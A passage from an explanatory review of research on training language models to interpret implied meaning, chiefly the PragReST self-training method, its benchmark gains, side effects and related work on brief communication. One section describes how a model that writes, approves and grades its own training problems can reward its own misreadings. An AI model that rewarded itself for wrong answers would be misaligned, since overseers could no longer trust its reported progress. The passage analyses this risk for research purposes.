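5. **Reinforcement learning.** The model writes eight new answers to each problem. An answer earns 2 points if the original model accepts it and up to 1 point for its layout. Training makes the better answers in each group more probable.

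In step 3, PragReST makes the same comparison as the Rational Speech Acts model, but in words instead of probabilities, and nobody has to list the alternatives.

In step 5, the size of the adjustment depends on how an answer compares with the other seven. The method subtracts the group's average score from the answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight answers have the right layout and two are correct. Correct answers score 3 and wrong ones 1, so the average is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. Each correct answer gets (3 − 1.5)/0.87, or about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. If six were correct, each correct answer would get only 0.58. If all eight were correct, the model would learn nothing from the comparison, so the researchers drop any problem that the model gets right all eight times after step 4.

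### What PragReST gained

Park and colleagues tested the trained models on LUDWIG, ALTPRAG, PragMega and MetoQA. PragMega has multiple-choice questions on several kinds of implied meaning, and MetoQA asks what a phrase stands for, as when "blue jacket" means a sailor. On the three tests scored for accuracy, PragReST raised the average by 5.37 points for Qwen3-8B and 5.50 for Qwen3-14B.

This table compares versions of Qwen3-14B. The versions in the second and third rows follow the earlier methods of Wu and Sravanthi and their colleagues.

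| Training | PragMega (%) | LUDWIG (%) | ALTPRAG (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Qwen3-14B | 81.66 | 82.67 | 7.78 |
| Preference tuning of deeper layers | 77.51 | 83.50 | 7.71 |
| Explanations from GPT-4o-mini | 81.07 | 83.17 | 7.53 |
| PragReST without comparing alternatives | 84.62 | 84.33 | 8.07 |
| PragReST | 85.80 | 86.50 | 8.14 |
| People | 86.37 | 86.20 | |

On MetoQA, the standard model scored 71.77 percent, PragReST without the comparison scored 76.15, and the full method scored 80.31, compared with 80.0 for people. The full method also raised the average accuracy of two other models, Gemma-4-E4B by 5.28 points and GPT-OSS-20B by 6.72.

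The version without the comparison went through the same steps, but the step 3 instruction was only to pay attention to context and intended meaning. It gained 3.0 points on average across the three accuracy tests, so more than half of PragReST's improvement came from practising on self-written problems. The comparison added the other 2.5 points. It produced 13 more correct answers on LUDWIG's 600 items and two more on PragMega, where the percentages imply a test of 169 questions.

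Such small differences could easily change from one training run to the next. Park and colleagues repeated the full method three times on Qwen3-14B, and its average on LUDWIG was 85.06 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.29. That average is lower than the 86.50 in their main table and close to the 84.33 for the version without the comparison, which they ran only once. In the repeated runs, reinforcement learning added little after supervised training. It raised the average from 84.62 to 86.00 on PragMega and from 84.17 to 85.06 on LUDWIG, but did not improve it on MetoQA.

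The evidence for the comparison is strongest on MetoQA, where it added four points, but even there the researchers did not repeat the run without it.

### Why the earlier methods did poorly

Neither of the earlier methods did well in this setup. Preference tuning of the deeper layers lowered Qwen3-8B's score on PragMega by about 6 points and Qwen3-14B's by 4. Training on GPT-4o-mini's explanations raised Qwen3-8B's LUDWIG score from 80.33 to 82.83 percent but lowered its PragMega score. Park and colleagues attribute the LUDWIG gain to training data that included an expanded version of LUDWIG.

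These results don't contradict the original studies. Sravanthi and colleagues improved models with 1 to 2 billion parameters that started far below human scores, while Qwen3-14B started within five points of people on LUDWIG and PragMega. Qwen3 also writes out its reasoning before it answers, so Park and colleagues had to adapt both methods. They showed the model the correct answers, had it write reasoning for them, and added that reasoning to Wu's training data. They also placed GPT-4o-mini's explanations after the model's own reasoning. The methods might do better if their inventors adapted them. Still, the results suggest that a method that works well on weak models may add little to stronger ones.

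### Mathematics, knowledge and other side effects

Training on a narrow task can damage a model's other abilities, so Park and colleagues also tested the models on mathematics and general knowledge. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many academic subjects, Qwen3-8B fell from 71.63 to 70.72 percent and Qwen3-14B rose from 72.87 to 75.10. On MATH-500, both models stayed within half a point of their original 97.40 percent. Their scores on problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, did not change.

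PragReST did no obvious harm, but the tests might not detect a modest decline. The mathematics scores count a problem as solved if any of eight attempts is right, so a model that had become less reliable could still get credit. The MMLU-Pro scores are based on only a tenth of the questions.

The researchers also tested the models on courtroom cross-examinations, where speakers do not share a purpose. In one exchange, a witness confirms that a defendant spoke voluntarily without a lawyer. The standard model judged this clear answer good for the witness's side, while the PragReST model recognised that it helped the other side. Overall, though, the models' ratings of harmful answers hardly correlated with people's before or after training. For Qwen3-14B, the correlation rose from 0.047 to 0.062, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The models had learned to interpret cooperative speakers, but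 there is little sign that this helped with hostile ones.

### When the model marks its own work

In PragReST, the model writes a problem, approves it, solves it, and then decides whether the solution is right. If it tends to misread a certain kind of reply, it can make the same mistake at every stage and receive a reward for it. For example, if it takes silence after an invitation as acceptance, it could write a story in which silence means yes, approve the story, and train itself to give that answer.

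Park and colleagues compared the model's judgements with their own on 100 answers and agreed with it on 80. Their published rates imply that the model accepted 50 answers, 11 of which the researchers rejected, and rejected 9 that the researchers accepted. If the same rate held during training, more than a fifth of the rewards for correctness went to answers that people would not accept. Some of these answers may have been unclear rather than wrong, because the researchers counted an answer as incorrect whenever either of them skipped it.

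People wrote LUDWIG's labels, so the judge's mistakes can't have inflated the LUDWIG scores directly. The final scores are therefore better evidence than the model's assessment of its own progress. However, they come from short written items, most with a fixed set of options, and none of the three accuracy tests involves taking part in a conversation. PragReST reached about the human average on all three, so they can show little further improvement.

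The training problems are also biased, because the prompt that produced them required every question to depend on pragmatic interpretation. A model trained only on such problems gets no practice in recognising when a remark is meant literally. The tests of Sato and colleagues had the same gap.

Park and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to sort the models' wrong answers on PragMega by type, and it agreed with people about as much as people agreed with one another. After PragReST training, errors from literal reading fell from 30 to 15, and cases where the model missed the speaker's purpose fell from 40 to 22. The opposite error, unsupported inference, did not decrease. Arai and Ren had found that error in stronger models.

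### Training for live conversation

All of these methods train interpretation. No published work from 2025 or 2026 seems to train a model specifically to produce implicatures, or to reply to a user's implicatures in live conversation. General preference tuning may teach some of this, since people can prefer a reply that responds to what they meant, but nobody has separated that effect from the other effects of tuning.

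Newer work on related subjects has the same limit. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) describes training models to detect mock politeness, in which courteous words carry an insult, using material from a television drama and the related novel and fan commentary. The researchers trained and tested comprehension only, and warned that the material could help someone write manipulative text. Hota and Jokinen improved replies to implied requests by adding information to the prompt, without training the model.

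*One Model, All Roles* (2026) trains a model in a setting closer to live conversation. The model plays every participant, and reinforcement learning rewards it for how the conversation ends. Only the outcome is scored, so every turn receives the same credit. This avoids judging individual replies, but it gives no special weight to implied meaning. If an assistant misreads "I'd rather just go to bed", apologises and ends the conversation on good terms, the training rewards the misreading along with the apology.

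The closest work on producing implicatures trains models to be brief. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, 2025) builds on the way people shorten descriptions as they share more history. Someone who first says "on the eighth floor patio of the computer science building" may say "on the patio" the next time, and the listener fills in the rest from common ground.

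Vaduguru and colleagues had two copies of Google's Gemma-3-12B play a game in which one describes a picture and the other picks it out from a set of four. Each picture comes up several times. At every turn, the speaker wrote four descriptions, and the researchers took the shortest one that led the listener to the right picture as the preferred answer. They paired it with each description that was longer or that failed, then trained the speaker on these pairs with a variant of direct preference optimization, without using human-written descriptions or human ratings.

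They then tested the trained speaker with people. Over a game with photographs, its descriptions became 41 percent shorter while the listeners' success rose by about 15 percent. With tangrams, abstract shapes with no obvious names, descriptions became 29 percent shorter and success rose by 27 percent. When the researchers rewarded only success instead of both success and brevity, messages grew 7 percent longer over the game with photographs. When they rewarded only brevity, messages became shorter but worked less well.

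*Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) describes a similar aim for text-only games. The study trained Gemma and Llama models and used GPT-4o-mini as the listener, after it performed much like people in a pilot study.

Short references, like implicatures, depend on what the listener can infer, but they don't convey an extra message. "On the patio" still names the place. But the same kind of reward could sometimes favour an implicature. If a listener infers "no" from "They're full until Friday", that reply succeeds as well as "No, they're full until Friday" and is shorter. Green and Carberry's program deleted the "no" for much the same reason. A reward for brevity would not teach a model to be tactful, because "I'd rather just go to bed" is longer than "No". To teach tact, a developer would also have to measure how the listener feels about the refusal.

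Training of this kind also depends on the model that plays the listener. If it catches hints that people miss, the speaker will learn to be too subtle for people. Models still have trouble predicting what a listener will conclude, even when the listener is a copy of themselves. In one game from Ahuja and colleagues, a model gives a clue to a point on a scale, such as one running from "ephemeral" to "permanent". Its teammate, a copy of the model with the same background stories, has to guess the point more closely than the other team. The teammate succeeded only about a third of the time, mostly because the model misjudged how its teammate would take the clue.
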